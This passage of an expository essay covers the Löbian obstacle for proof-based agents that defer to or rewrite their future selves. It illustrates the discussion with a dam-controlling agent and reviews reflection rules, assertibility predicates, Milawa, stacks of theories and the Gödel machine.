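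Another of their objections applies more directly to the agent. They imagine Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof, taken a teacher's word for it, or heard it from a fellow student she decided wasn't lying. Her memory preserves the theorem the same way in each case. If the agent's working beliefs include guesses and reports as well as theorems, it may not be able to tell on Wednesday which sentences it proved. To reuse sentences safely, the agent must store only those it has proved. It relies on this restriction each time it uses a lemma, but it doesn't need to state it as a premise.

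### When the stored text has changed

Christensen and Kornblith also argue that people reconstruct what they remember, drawing on their other beliefs, rather than retrieving unchanged files from a "Hall of Records". In one of their examples, Sam originally had good reasons to believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. He has forgotten those reasons and still remembers the fact only because it fits with nonsense from a crackpot's book about Vikings. They conclude that his belief is no longer justified. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation*, a 2002 reply to Christensen and Kornblith, defends Burge's view that memory preserves content, but accepts that a defender has to specify the mechanism that preserves it.

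A program that stores sentences on a disk relies on copying, which can fail. Changing a single bit can turn 300 into 812 in binary. The dam agent's lemma would then state that its rule is safe for any inflow up to 812 cubic metres per second. The agent could approve the rule during a flood of 700 cubic metres per second and let water flow over the dam.

This danger is separate from the Löbian problem. An agent that starts from a log entry has to make two inferences:

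1. The log contains an entry for a proof of φ, so a proof of φ exists.
2. A proof of φ exists, so φ.

A corrupted log can make the first inference go wrong. The agent can guard against this with backup copies and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that usually reveal whether its contents have changed. Even with a perfect log, the agent would still lack a general justification for the second inference. If T is sound, the second inference never leads from a truth to a falsehood, but a damaged disk can still make the first one fail.

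To justify the first inference, the agent could adopt the axiom that its disk never alters a file. This may be false, but it is an ordinary claim about hardware that the agent can add to a description of its machine without contradiction. The corresponding axiom for the second inference, however, would make the agent's theory inconsistent.

Malmgren notes that preserved warrant lasts only as long as nothing defeats it. In one of her examples, a person is told that the source of a theorem is highly unreliable. A failed disk test could similarly defeat the agent's warrant for its stored conclusions and give it a reason to recheck them.

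How the agent stores a conclusion affects how much harm corruption can do. If it kept the full proof, rechecking will often reveal a changed line, because the line no longer follows from those above it, but a sentence stored without its proof can't be checked this way. If the altered sentence contradicts T, the agent's working beliefs become inconsistent, and it can then derive that any action is safe. Keeping only the sentence is the easiest way to avoid the Löbian difficulty, but it leaves the agent more exposed to memory faults.

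### Lemmas the agent has not yet proved

The agent could use φ on Wednesday because φ was a particular sentence it had already proved. Suppose that on Monday the agent must decide whether to give up an emergency spillway permanently. It expects that by Friday it will have proved enough about the river to run the gates without one. On Monday, it can affirm the truth of everything in its store by asserting each sentence individually. But the plan depends on sentences that will enter the store later, and the agent does not yet know what they will be.

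As in the register example, the agent knows only that each new lemma will be a theorem of T, so it would need the soundness schema to conclude that they will all be true. On Friday it won't need the schema for any of the new lemmas, because it will have derived each one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a natural way for an agent to vouch for such a growing store, by induction over time steps. Let Bₜ be the set of sentences that the agent believes at step t.

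1. Every sentence in B₀ is true.
2. If every sentence in Bₜ is true, then every sentence in Bₜ₊₁ is true, because the agent adds only what follows from its existing beliefs by valid rules.
3. So at every step, everything the agent believes is true.

Line 2 is reasonable as long as the agent's memory copies Bₜ faithfully into the next step. Valid rules do not lead from truths to falsehoods, so if the agent believes something false, at least one of its starting beliefs must have been false.

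The base case, line 1, assumes there is no such error. The starting beliefs include the axioms of T, so the agent has to assume that those axioms are all true. Someone outside T who accepts its axioms would grant this immediately. But the agent was looking for a proof that its reasoning is sound, and the base case and line 2 together already amount to that.

No consistent T can prove the steps of the argument through line 3 for an agent that will eventually list every theorem of T, because T would then prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

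T can't even state line 1 in full, because no formula of T defines truth for all of T's own sentences. An agent could add a truth predicate (a new symbol meaning "is true", with axioms to govern it) and prove in the larger theory that every theorem of T is true. But it would then be reasoning in the larger theory, and the base case doesn't cover the new axioms. Weaver likewise points out that truth predicates that don't apply to statements about truth cover only the reasoning carried out in the original system.

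The agent can complete a version of the induction for a future self that uses fewer axioms. If T is Peano arithmetic, the agent can pick a finite list of axioms and prove that a future self confined to that list will add only truths to the store. It could then give up the spillway on Monday if it can also prove that lemmas derived from the list will be enough to run the gates. But if the list is strong enough for Löb's theorem to apply, Monday's proof must use axioms that are not on it. The future self therefore could not repeat the proof for itself, and to approve a similar plan it would have to confine its own successor to a still weaker list.

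## Acting on "I can prove it" without asserting soundness

The dam agent could approve a plan for a future self whose reasoning used fewer axioms, but that self would then need a still weaker successor. Other remedies keep the same axioms. Some change what the agent may do once it knows a statement is provable, while others change the rules for belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows.

### The reflection rule

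The soundness schema is a set of statements of the form □φ → φ. The reflection rule lets the agent conclude φ once it has proved □φ with no suppositions still open.

Unlike the schema, the rule adds no theorems if T is Σ₁-sound, meaning that every existence claim T proves is true. □φ is an existence claim because it means that some number codes a proof of φ. So if T proves □φ, then □φ is true, and T has a proof of φ that doesn't use the rule.

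Consistency alone does not make it safe to add the reflection rule to a theory. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. T is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. T proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and any such proof would also be a proof in T. T therefore proves □(0 = 1), and with the reflection rule it would prove 0 = 1.

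The agent cannot prove that the rule is harmless, even when it is. Suppose T proved that the rule adds no theorems. With the rule, a proof of □(0 = 1) leads to a proof of 0 = 1, so T would prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), which is the instance of the soundness schema for □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □(0 = 1), the claim that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, which is false if T is consistent. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) gives a related result that if T is consistent, a certain weak base theory never proves that provability with the rule coincides with provability without it. A designer who already believes T's existence claims has to supply the reason for giving an agent the rule.

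The rule does help an agent that has lost a proof. If the dam agent accepts Monday's log entry as accurate, it has □φ outright and may conclude φ without repeating the ten-hour search.

The rule does not help the agent on Monday in the two-register example. Monday's self supposes that Tuesday's self writes x and y, and derives □C(x, y) under that supposition. It has not proved □C(x, y) outright, so the rule doesn't apply. If the rule did work inside suppositions, the agent could suppose □φ, conclude φ, and then drop the supposition to obtain □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove everything.

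Fact (A) in the proof of Löb's theorem has the same restriction in the opposite direction. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ, but T does not in general prove φ → □φ, since a true statement may have no proof in T. Both rules apply only to what the agent has already proved, but when it plans, it considers proofs that its later self might find.

### How far the rule shortens proofs

A rule that adds no theorems can still shorten proofs. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* credits the rule to Rohit Parikh and calls provability with it "fast provability". In *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), Parikh began by asking whether it means anything to claim that a number like 67^(257^729) has an Arabic numeral when nobody could write it out.

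A self-referential sentence shows how large the saving can be. Let N be a huge number with a short name, such as 10^(10^100). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to "R has no proof in T shorter than N symbols". If T is consistent, three things hold.

- R has no proof shorter than N symbols. If it had one, T could check that proof and conclude that R is false, so T would prove both R and its negation.
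- R is still provable. Only finitely many strings are shorter than N symbols, and a long enough proof can go through them one by one.
- T has a short proof of □R. Either no string below the limit is a proof of R, and then the long check proves R, or some string is, and then R is provable anyway.

The proof of □R stays short because it refers to N by a short description instead of writing it out. One use of the reflection rule then gives R, whose proof would otherwise take at least 10^(10^100) symbols. N can be any number with a short description, provided T can prove that the description picks out a number. So no function that T can prove to be defined everywhere limits how much longer the ordinary proof may be.

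R is an artificial sentence, though, and the argument gives no reason to expect similar savings for a lemma about gates and rivers.

The rule is also harmless only for ordinary provability. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018), in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*, study stronger notions. A sentence is 1-provable if it follows from a theory's axioms and all true statements of the form "every number passes a certain finite check". Peano arithmetic proves that its own consistency is 1-provable by considering two cases. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, its consistency is a true statement of this form, so it is one of the extra axioms. If it is inconsistent, it proves everything. An agent that moved from "φ is 1-provable" to φ would therefore gain the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a theorem, which Peano arithmetic lacks.

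Kolmakov and Beklemishev show exactly how much the agent would gain. The sentences that Peano arithmetic proves to be 1-provable are those that follow when we add its soundness schema, then the soundness schema for the enlarged theory, and so on through a transfinite sequence of length ε₀, an infinite ordinal. Here too, a proof that a sentence is 1-provable is sometimes much shorter than a proof of the sentence from the added schemas.

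### A wider licence to act

Weaver first proposed that a proof that φ is provable (□φ) should permit the agent to do whatever a proof of φ would permit. This rule covers cases where an assistant reports that φ has been proved or where the proof is too long to write out, but Weaver shows that it misses other cases in which the agent seems to know enough to act.

Suppose φ would license an action and the agent proves "φ or □φ". The action is fine in either case, because φ is true if it is provable. But the agent may be unable to prove either half separately, and the wider licence requires a proof of one of them. Weaver credits Cameron Freer with this version of the problem.

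Gödel's unprovable sentence, G, is an example. T proves that G is equivalent to "T does not prove G", so by pure logic it also proves "G or □G". Yet if T proves only true existence claims, it proves none of G, □G and □□G. An agent that must prove one of these before acting on G would never act, although anyone who trusts T can see that G is true. The reflection rule doesn't help, because T never proves □G.

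The other failure concerns general statements of the form "for every n, φ(n)". If φ(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", the agent can prove that every instance is provable, but it cannot prove the general statement that T is consistent. Under the wider licence, the agent could act on a proof in T that T proves its own consistency, but no such proof exists if T is consistent and proves only true existence claims.

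A designer could add a clause for each of these cases, but Weaver wanted a principled rule. Letting a sentence license whatever it would license with every provability symbol (□) deleted would license false claims. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Deleting both mentions of provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the false claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

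### Any number of boxes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered allowing any number of nested □, but this failed too. The difficulty is easiest to see when the boxes are in front of the goal. Here □ᵏG means G with k boxes in front, and the agent takes action a if T proves "if a, then □ᵏG" for some k.

Suppose tomorrow's self may use at most three boxes. If it takes action b, it has found a proof of "if b, then □³G", or of something at least as strong. Assume also that b is the output of a computation T can describe, so that if tomorrow's self takes b, T can prove that it does. By fact (B), today's self can then derive □⁴G, so it can defer to tomorrow's self if its own limit is four. Because each deferral requires one more box, tomorrow's self can defer only to a self with a limit of two, and the limit reaches zero after a few more days.

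Removing the limit doesn't solve this. Tomorrow's self might use any k, depending on which proof it finds, so today's self can derive only that □ᵏ⁺¹G holds for some k. To act, today's self must prove G with a particular number of boxes, and no number is large enough for every k.

The criterion could instead accept the weaker conclusion "for some k, □ᵏG". Today's self would then learn that this conclusion is provable and would have to infer the conclusion itself. That inference requires another instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if T already proves the conclusion.

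### Separate rules for internal and external actions

The 2013 paper describes a way to avoid the soundness schema by using separate criteria for external and internal actions. External actions, such as opening a gate, still require a proof that they achieve the goal. Internal actions, such as rewriting code, require a proof that the resulting program will take external actions only after proving in T that they achieve the goal, and will change itself only under this same rule for internal actions.

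The agent can often prove this by examining the new program, so it never needs to infer "b achieves the goal" from "T proves that b achieves the goal".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected to having separate rules for internal and external actions. They wanted an agent to judge a change to itself by its consequences, like any other change to the world. A physical agent also has no clear boundary between the two kinds of action. For example, a robot arm that replaces one of the agent's memory chips acts on the outside world and also changes the agent. Applying the external rule here brings back the Löbian obstacle, and applying the internal rule requires someone to decide in advance which physical events count as internal.

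The internal rule is also too permissive. A program that never opens a gate satisfies it, because it never takes an external action without a proof. The agent could replace itself with such a program, even if the goal requires action. A designer can also require the new program to be at least as useful as the old one, but proving that again requires reasoning about the consequences of later choices.

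### Assertible instead of true

T could not complete the induction from true axioms to true theorems, partly because no formula of T defines truth for all of T's sentences. Weaver's second remedy replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which is an argument that actually justifies it, not merely a derivation in some formal system.

Weaver adds to T a predicate ■, where ■φ means "φ is assertible", along with axioms governing it. "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both parts are, and "φ or ψ" exactly when at least one part is. "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when every instance is. If φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ. An axiom scheme called capture, φ → ■φ, applies to every formula, including formulas that contain ■. A "jump axiom" states that all the other axioms are assertible.

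The enlarged theory, T■, can then complete a version of the induction.

1. Every axiom of T■ is assertible. The jump axiom covers all the others, and capture covers the jump axiom.
2. The rule of inference leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences.
3. So every theorem of T■ is assertible.

T■ proves line 3 as a single statement about all its own theorems. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

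Löb's theorem doesn't lead to a contradiction here, because T■ lacks the step from ■φ to φ, which Weaver calls release. With release, T■ could go from "φ is provable" to ■φ and then to φ, which would give it the whole soundness schema. Weaver also has a philosophical reason for leaving release out. The statement ■φ → φ affirms the validity of every proof, including proofs that might use that statement.

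A version of the liar paradox shows that adding release would lead to a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". Assume L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is, so L is false. With release, a false sentence could not be assertible, so L would not be assertible. But this is equivalent to L, so L would also be true.

T■ must also leave out the general law that every statement is either true or false, at least for statements containing ■. Weaver shows that T■ would otherwise prove that a contradiction is assertible.

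Weaver then adopts what he calls the box rule, under which ■φ licenses any action that φ licenses. This handles both cases where the earlier licence failed. In the first, the agent has "φ or □φ" and gets "φ or ■φ", because whatever is provable is assertible. Capture turns this into "■φ or ■φ", which is ■φ. In the second, the agent proves that every instance φ(n) is provable, so it can conclude that every instance is assertible, and therefore that the general statement is too.

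The box rule is safe for arithmetic if T is sound. Reasoning from outside T■, Weaver proves that T■ then proves no false arithmetical statement φ, nor ■φ, ■■φ, and so on for such a φ. It isn't enough for T to be consistent. If T is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, T■ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

The agent itself has much less assurance. It proves that all its theorems are assertible, but Weaver observes that treating every sentence as assertible satisfies all the axioms, so T■ can never prove that any sentence, even 0 = 1, is not assertible. The agent's own reasoning therefore does not justify acting on ■φ, and the justification again comes from a designer who believes that T is sound.

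In earlier systems, Weaver allowed release as a rule, so an agent that had proved ■φ outright could conclude φ. The rule resembles the reflection rule and has a similar justification. He left it out of T■ because it complicates the self-verification result. A theorem whose proof used the rule k times would be provably assertible only with k + 1 copies of ■ in front of it.

### Deferral with assertibility

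These licences let an agent act on one judgement at a time. Weaver recognises that deferring to a future self is harder, because the present self has to approve every judgement the future self might make. He suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only proves theorems and reports them. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The agent then acts only on judgements it has received and approved, but it can no longer leave decisions to its future self.

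His other suggestion lets the later selves act, and it resembles the attempt with nested boxes. Number the agent's successive selves 1, 2, 3 and so on. Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the theory, with the axioms

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever.

Self number i may act if it proves that its action leads to ■^κᵢ G, meaning G with κᵢ copies of ■ in front. Monday's self can now approve leaving the registers open if it knows that Tuesday's self will take an action that meets its own criterion.

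1. Tuesday's self takes an action b only if it has proved "if b, then ■^κ₂ G".
2. Whatever it has proved is assertible, so "if b, then ■^κ₂ G" is assertible.
3. If Tuesday's self takes b, then by capture it is assertible that it takes b.
4. So ■^κ₂ G is assertible, which puts one more ■ in front of G.
5. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, this is ■^κ₁ G, and Monday's criterion is met.

Tuesday's self can approve Wednesday's in the same way, and all of them reason in the same theory.

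No ordinary whole numbers can satisfy all the axioms for κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, because a sequence of whole numbers can't decrease forever. But whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, and every proof uses only finitely many, so adding them all to the original theory introduces no contradiction. The constants behave like unspecified, very large numbers, which is how Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁.

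Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard, and he thinks the problem as posed probably has no standard solution. These criteria also do not obey his own box rule. Monday's self proves only that it is assertible, some unspecified number of times over, that the registers will end up empty or right, and not that they will. The theory in which it proves this cannot prove that anything is not assertible.

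### Belief without positive introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists also use logics of knowledge and belief to describe agents, where Kφ means the agent knows φ and Bφ means it believes φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the usual versions fail if the agent can consider self-referential sentences.

The derivation of Löb's theorem needs such sentences and three principles, which correspond to facts (A), (B) and (C) about provability. First, the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Second, if it believes φ → ψ and φ, it believes ψ. Third, if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ (positive introspection). The standard logic of belief includes all three, along with an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, so adding such sentences to it quickly leads to a contradiction.

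1. The agent does not believe 0 = 1, by the consistency axiom.
2. So "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem, because its first half is false.
3. The agent believes the conditional in line 2, because it believes every theorem.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes 0 = 1, which contradicts line 1.

Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection for both belief and knowledge. For belief, he replaces it with one of two weaker conditions, each of which gives a different logic. In the first, the agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. In the second, it believes φ only if it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. He rejects a stronger condition, on which the agent believes that everything it believes is knowledge, because this would bring positive introspection back. He also keeps the principle that whatever is known is true.

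A proof-based agent cannot give up positive introspection. For provability in T, positive introspection is the formula □φ → □□φ, which is fact (C), and any theory as strong as Peano arithmetic proves it. The new logics therefore don't describe an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T, though they could describe a person who sometimes fails to notice their own beliefs.

The logics also have a problem unrelated to introspection. They keep the principles that the agent knows every theorem and that whatever it knows is true. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L. This proves L, and since the agent knows every theorem, it knows L, which is a contradiction.

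Allowing self-reference only for belief doesn't remove the contradiction. Let M be equivalent to "the agent does not believe M". If the agent knew M, it would believe M, since knowledge entails belief. But M would also be true, so the agent would not believe M. It is therefore a theorem that the agent doesn't know M, and the agent knows and believes this theorem. Under either of Ahrenbach's conditions on belief, the agent then doesn't believe M. That proves M, so the agent knows M, which is a contradiction.

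So blocking the derivation of Löb's theorem is not enough to make self-reference safe. Weaver avoids these contradictions by refusing to infer φ from ■φ, while Ahrenbach's logics keep the corresponding inference for knowledge.

### Soundness as a belief outside the theory

Another response, from online discussion of the obstacle, is that the agent doesn't need to prove that T is sound, because any agent that acts on T's theorems already treats them as reliable. On this view, soundness is a belief about how T's formulas relate to the world and not a formula of T, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Similarly, a chess program contains the rules of chess but no statement that they are the correct rules. If Monday's self is willing to act on its own proofs, it should be equally willing to rely on Tuesday's.

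It is hard to say what the extra belief would make the agent do differently. If the belief changes none of its decisions, the agent still needs a proof in T before it acts, and it still seals the registers. If the belief does change its decisions, we can write it down as axioms and add them to T to get a new theory, T′. An agent that reasons in T′ can prove that whatever T proves is true, so Monday's self can leave the registers open, provided Tuesday's self acts only on proofs in T.

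But Monday's self has acted on a proof in T′. If Tuesday's self has the same abilities, it may also act on proofs in T′. T′ cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent can trust only a weaker version of itself. If every self, including Monday's, is instead restricted to acting on proofs in T, Monday's self can no longer leave the registers open, because the argument for doing so is a proof in T′.

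An agent can use a theory without asserting that the theory is sound. But to defer to Tuesday's self, Monday's self has to predict that Tuesday's use of the theory will turn out well.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa, a working theorem prover by Jared Davis, shows how much an agent can do without making that prediction. It starts with a simple proof checker and can replace it with more powerful ones while running. Davis and Myreen (2015) discuss it in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*.

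The initial checker accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step, while later checkers accept larger steps. For example, one extension lets a proof go from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step, where the initial checker would need several. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, later checkers can also treat conditional rewriting as a single step. Conditional rewriting replaces one expression with an equal one when certain conditions hold.

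Before each replacement, Milawa requires a proof of the following statement:

if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then some proof of φ exists that the initial checker would accept.

This means that φ is provable in Milawa's logic, not that φ is true. The statement is therefore not an instance of the soundness schema, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. The initial checker verifies the first replacement, which can then check the proof for the next one, and so on.

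After a switch, Milawa adds φ to its theorems as soon as the new checker accepts a proof of it. It never constructs the longer proof that the initial checker would have accepted. In effect, the program moves from "φ is provable" to φ, as the reflection rule does, and like that rule it shortens proofs without adding new theorems. The preparation takes a lot of computation. Myreen (2019) gives the size of the proof file for the whole series of replacements as 4 gigabytes, and checking it took 16 hours on a state-of-the-art Lisp system.

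Milawa does not prove that its own logic is sound. Davis and Myreen proved this in a different theorem prover, HOL4, and showed that Milawa's kernel, the 1,700 lines of Lisp on which everything else depends, implements the logic faithfully. They combined this with a verification of the Lisp system down to x86 machine code. The final theorem is that Milawa, running on that system, never claims to have proved anything false.

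The dam agent could use Milawa's method to install a faster proof checker. It would prove that the new checker accepts only theorems of T, just as Monday's self can prove that Tuesday's self will write only pairs that T proves correct. That proof is enough for Milawa, which only has to produce theorems of a fixed logic. But the dam agent must keep the water below the top of the dam, so before it could approve a later gate setting in advance, it would still have to show that what T proves about the river is true.

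### Self-modification that carries proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a similar discipline for programs that can change the rules they run by. A proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. A gate, which should be small and mechanical, checks the evidence and admits or rejects the change. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and verifier divide the work the same way, but Amin's gate checks whatever condition its policy sets, which need not concern expected utility.

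In her main example, the program is a tower of interpreters, in which each level determines how the level below it runs. The policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, which may give meaning to new expressions but must preserve the results of those that already worked. The evidence is a proof checkable in Lean, a proof assistant. The gate admits a change that lets a number act as multiplication, making (2 3 4) evaluate to 24, because the change preserves existing results, such as 3 for (+ 1 2). It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, since no proof could show that this preserves the old results.

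Milawa's requirement rules out new theorems, whereas Amin's policy allows new behaviour as long as existing behaviour is preserved. Under such a policy, the dam agent could add a routine for a newly installed gate while keeping its existing responses. It would know that the addition had not damaged those responses, but not that the new routine would keep the water below the top of the dam.

In the tower, the program can also change a gate's policy, but only if the gate one level up approves, so no gate has to certify a change to its own standard. The design still relies on a trusted proof-checking kernel, and Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

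## What the obstacle does to long plans

An agent that plans many steps ahead can choose every action now, choose in advance a response to each possible observation, or leave some choices to its later reasoning. Only the last option requires it to trust proofs it has not seen. How much trust it needs depends on how its later decisions rely on one another, not on how long the plan runs.

### Three ways to plan ten days

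Suppose the dam agent has to plan ten days of gate settings. Each morning it reads one of four river levels (low, normal, high or flood) and then sets the gates.

The simplest plan is a list of ten gate settings that the agent will carry out whatever the river does. Four possible readings on each of ten mornings give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, and the list must keep the water below the top in all of them. That may require keeping the gates wide open from the first day, which would empty the reservoir in a dry week.

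A table of responses avoids this waste. It needs an entry for every sequence of readings the agent could have seen by each morning: 4 for the first morning, 16 for the second, and so on up to 1,048,576 for the tenth. The total is 1,398,100 entries. With ten more days, the last morning alone would need more than a trillion.

A short rule, such as "open one gate if the river is normal and two if it is high", can sometimes replace the table. A single proof by induction over the days may then cover every history, but the agent has to find both the rule and the proof today.

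If the agent defers instead, it chooses only today's setting. This is very useful in long plans, because by the fourth morning the agent will have seen one of the 256 possible sequences of readings and can ignore the other 255.

In all these plans, the agent's later behaviour comes from a program it could write today. The plans differ in how the agent can prove that the program works. With a list, a table or a simple rule, it can derive the gate settings from the readings in T and then show that they keep the water below the top. With deferral, the program will choose whatever setting a proof in T supports, and since nobody has found that proof yet, the agent needs the soundness schema.

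Many plans fix some choices and defer others. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, so it should set off now and decide the details of the route and tomorrow's actions later. He expects near-future consequences like these to be easy to prove.

Whether the obstacle affects a long plan depends on which decisions the agent leaves open. Suppose an agent walking to a shop commits to a route that it knows takes twenty minutes, and won't reconsider on the way. It can then prove, without trusting its later reasoning, that it will reach the shop. But if it may change its route whenever it proves in its formal system T that another is better, it must first rule out a proof in T that walking into the river is better.

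### Counting deferrals

An agent needs to trust its future reasoning whenever it leaves a decision to be made later, even ten seconds later. If it has already proved that every action in a plan is safe, it can carry out the plan without this trust, even if the plan has a thousand steps and takes thirty years.

The total number of deferred choices doesn't matter either. If Monday's self leaves the settings of a thousand separate gates to Tuesday's self, it needs to trust only one theory, the one Tuesday's self will reason in, because the soundness schema for that theory covers all thousand proofs.

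The choices can even fall on different days. Suppose the dam has a red line two metres below the top. Monday's self reasons in a theory T1, and every later self reasons in a weaker theory T0, whose soundness schema T1 proves. Each morning, the later self may choose a setting only if it finds a proof in T0 that the setting will keep the water below the red line until the next morning. If it finds no such proof, it uses a fallback setting. Monday's self has already proved that the fallback will keep the water below the line for another day, provided the water starts below it.

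Monday's self can then argue by induction.

1. The water is below the red line on the first morning.
2. If the water is below the line on some morning, the later self chooses either the fallback or a setting that T0 proves will hold the line.
3. Whatever T0 proves is true, so the water is still below the line the next morning.
4. So the water stays below the line on every day.

Monday's self has now approved an unlimited number of later decisions by trusting a single weaker theory. This works because each later self only has to prove something about one day, and doesn't have to prove that the selves after it reason soundly.

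But the arrangement rules out some good plans. Tuesday's self is not allowed to let the water cross the red line just because it expects Thursday's self to find a way to bring it down again. To approve that, Tuesday's self would have to trust proofs that Thursday's self has yet to find. Monday's self would then be relying on a proof by Tuesday's self that itself relies on later proofs, and each level of nesting needs its own step of trust.

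### A finite stack of theories

Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple way to supply several steps of trust, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They start with T0 = ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, T2 is T1 plus the schema for T1, and so on. In general, Tₙ₊₁ has every statement of the form

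if Tₙ proves φ, then φ

among its axioms. Each theory proves that the one below it is sound, but by Löb's theorem none of them can prove this about itself, if it is consistent.

An agent that reasons in T7 every day cannot approve leaving even one decision to its unchanged future self. On Monday it would need to know that whatever it proves in T7 on Tuesday will be true, but T7 guarantees this only for proofs in T6 and the theories below it.

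Now suppose that the agent runs the same code every day, and that this code reads a clock and chooses the agent's theory by the date. It uses T7 on day 0, T6 on day 1, and so on down to T0 on day 7. On day 0, the agent can argue as follows.

1. Tomorrow's self will take an action b only if T6 proves that b achieves the goal.
2. T7 has the axiom "if T6 proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal".
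3. So if tomorrow's self takes b, the goal comes about.

The day 1 action b may be a deferral to day 2. Day 0's self does not need to examine that deferral separately, because the proof in T6 that b achieves the goal already covers everything that follows from b. Day 1's self will have found this proof by trusting T5, just as day 0's self trusts T6. The agent can approve seven nested deferrals in this way, the last from T1 on day 6 to T0 on day 7.

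On day 7 the agent can still act, but it can no longer approve an action whose success depends on its own later proofs. It would seal the two registers rather than leave them for the next day. Every plan made with a finite stack has to end like this, with a list, table or rule that some version of the agent has proved will work without further trust in later proofs.

The agent also has to assume that its clock works. If the clock stuck at day 0, the agent would use T7 again on day 1, and the argument above would not cover its actions. This is an assumption about hardware, like the assumption that a disk does not alter its files, and the agent can adopt it without contradiction.

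A counter would be less wasteful than a clock. The agent could lower it only when approving an action that depended on a later self's reasoning, so a week spent following a fixed list would not lower it.

### What the weakening costs

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses "Löbian obstacle" to mean the consequence that agents in a sequence must use successively weaker theories if each proves that building the next one achieves the goal. How bad this is depends on what the later theories can no longer prove.

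For example, T7 proves that T6 is consistent, but T6 does not prove this. A self that reasons in T6 could not take an action whose only justification relied on that fact, but it is hard to think of a gate setting whose justification would need it. The weakest theory in this stack is ZFC, and a commenter on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, the post that presented LaVictoire's introductory note, observes that ZFC is enough for almost any mathematical problem people are interested in.

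The agent can also keep using what it has already proved. Suppose it proves a lemma φ in T7 on day 0. Day 1's self then reasons in T6 with φ as an extra axiom. If it proves ψ this way, T6 alone proves "if φ, then ψ". Day 0's self trusts T6 and has proved φ, so it can conclude that ψ is true. Later selves can pass on their lemmas by the same argument.

Weaker theories can also need longer proofs. For example, the self-referential sentence R has no proof in T0 shorter than 10^(10^100) symbols. T0 has a short proof that R is provable in T0, and T1's extra axioms allow R to be derived directly from that. An agent using T0 has to carry out the long check, unless the designer has also given it the reflection rule.

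The number of levels seems a more serious limit, though a designer can easily raise it. If an agent's goal covers its whole life, almost every action depends on what it decides later, so it may use up a level with each decision. At ten decisions a second, T7 would last less than a second, and a theory a billion levels up would last a little over three years. The designer could instead choose 10¹⁰⁰ levels, a number that takes only a few symbols to write. The higher theories need not be harder to believe in either. According to Fallenstein and Soares, ZFC together with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal establishes that Tₙ is consistent for every n. Such a cardinal is a kind of infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one.

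So a finite stack could outlast any machine, but Fallenstein and Soares still don't find it very satisfactory. They wanted an agent that could justify leaving itself as it is. An agent with a finite stack can approve a later self only if that self trusts less than it does, which rules out a successor that keeps its full theory or learns stronger axioms. The designer also has to choose the number of levels in advance, although unending sequences of theories, which need a different construction, can remove that limit for some goals.

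### The Gödel machine's default

The agents discussed so far need a proof before they may rely on their later selves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead keeps running its current code by default, and needs a proof only before it may change that code.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One acts on the world, perhaps quite badly, while the other searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own initial code. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

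u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present code),

where u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Once it has a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, this makes the machine a utility maximiser that demands proof, whereas the parent and offspring in the original problem only prove that a goal will come about.

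The right-hand side of the target theorem includes whatever the unchanged machine would do later, such as finding an even better program next week. Schmidhuber concludes from this that the machine's rewrites are "globally optimal". Any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative, so the machine never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in general they must also be true, since consistent axioms can still describe the hardware incorrectly.

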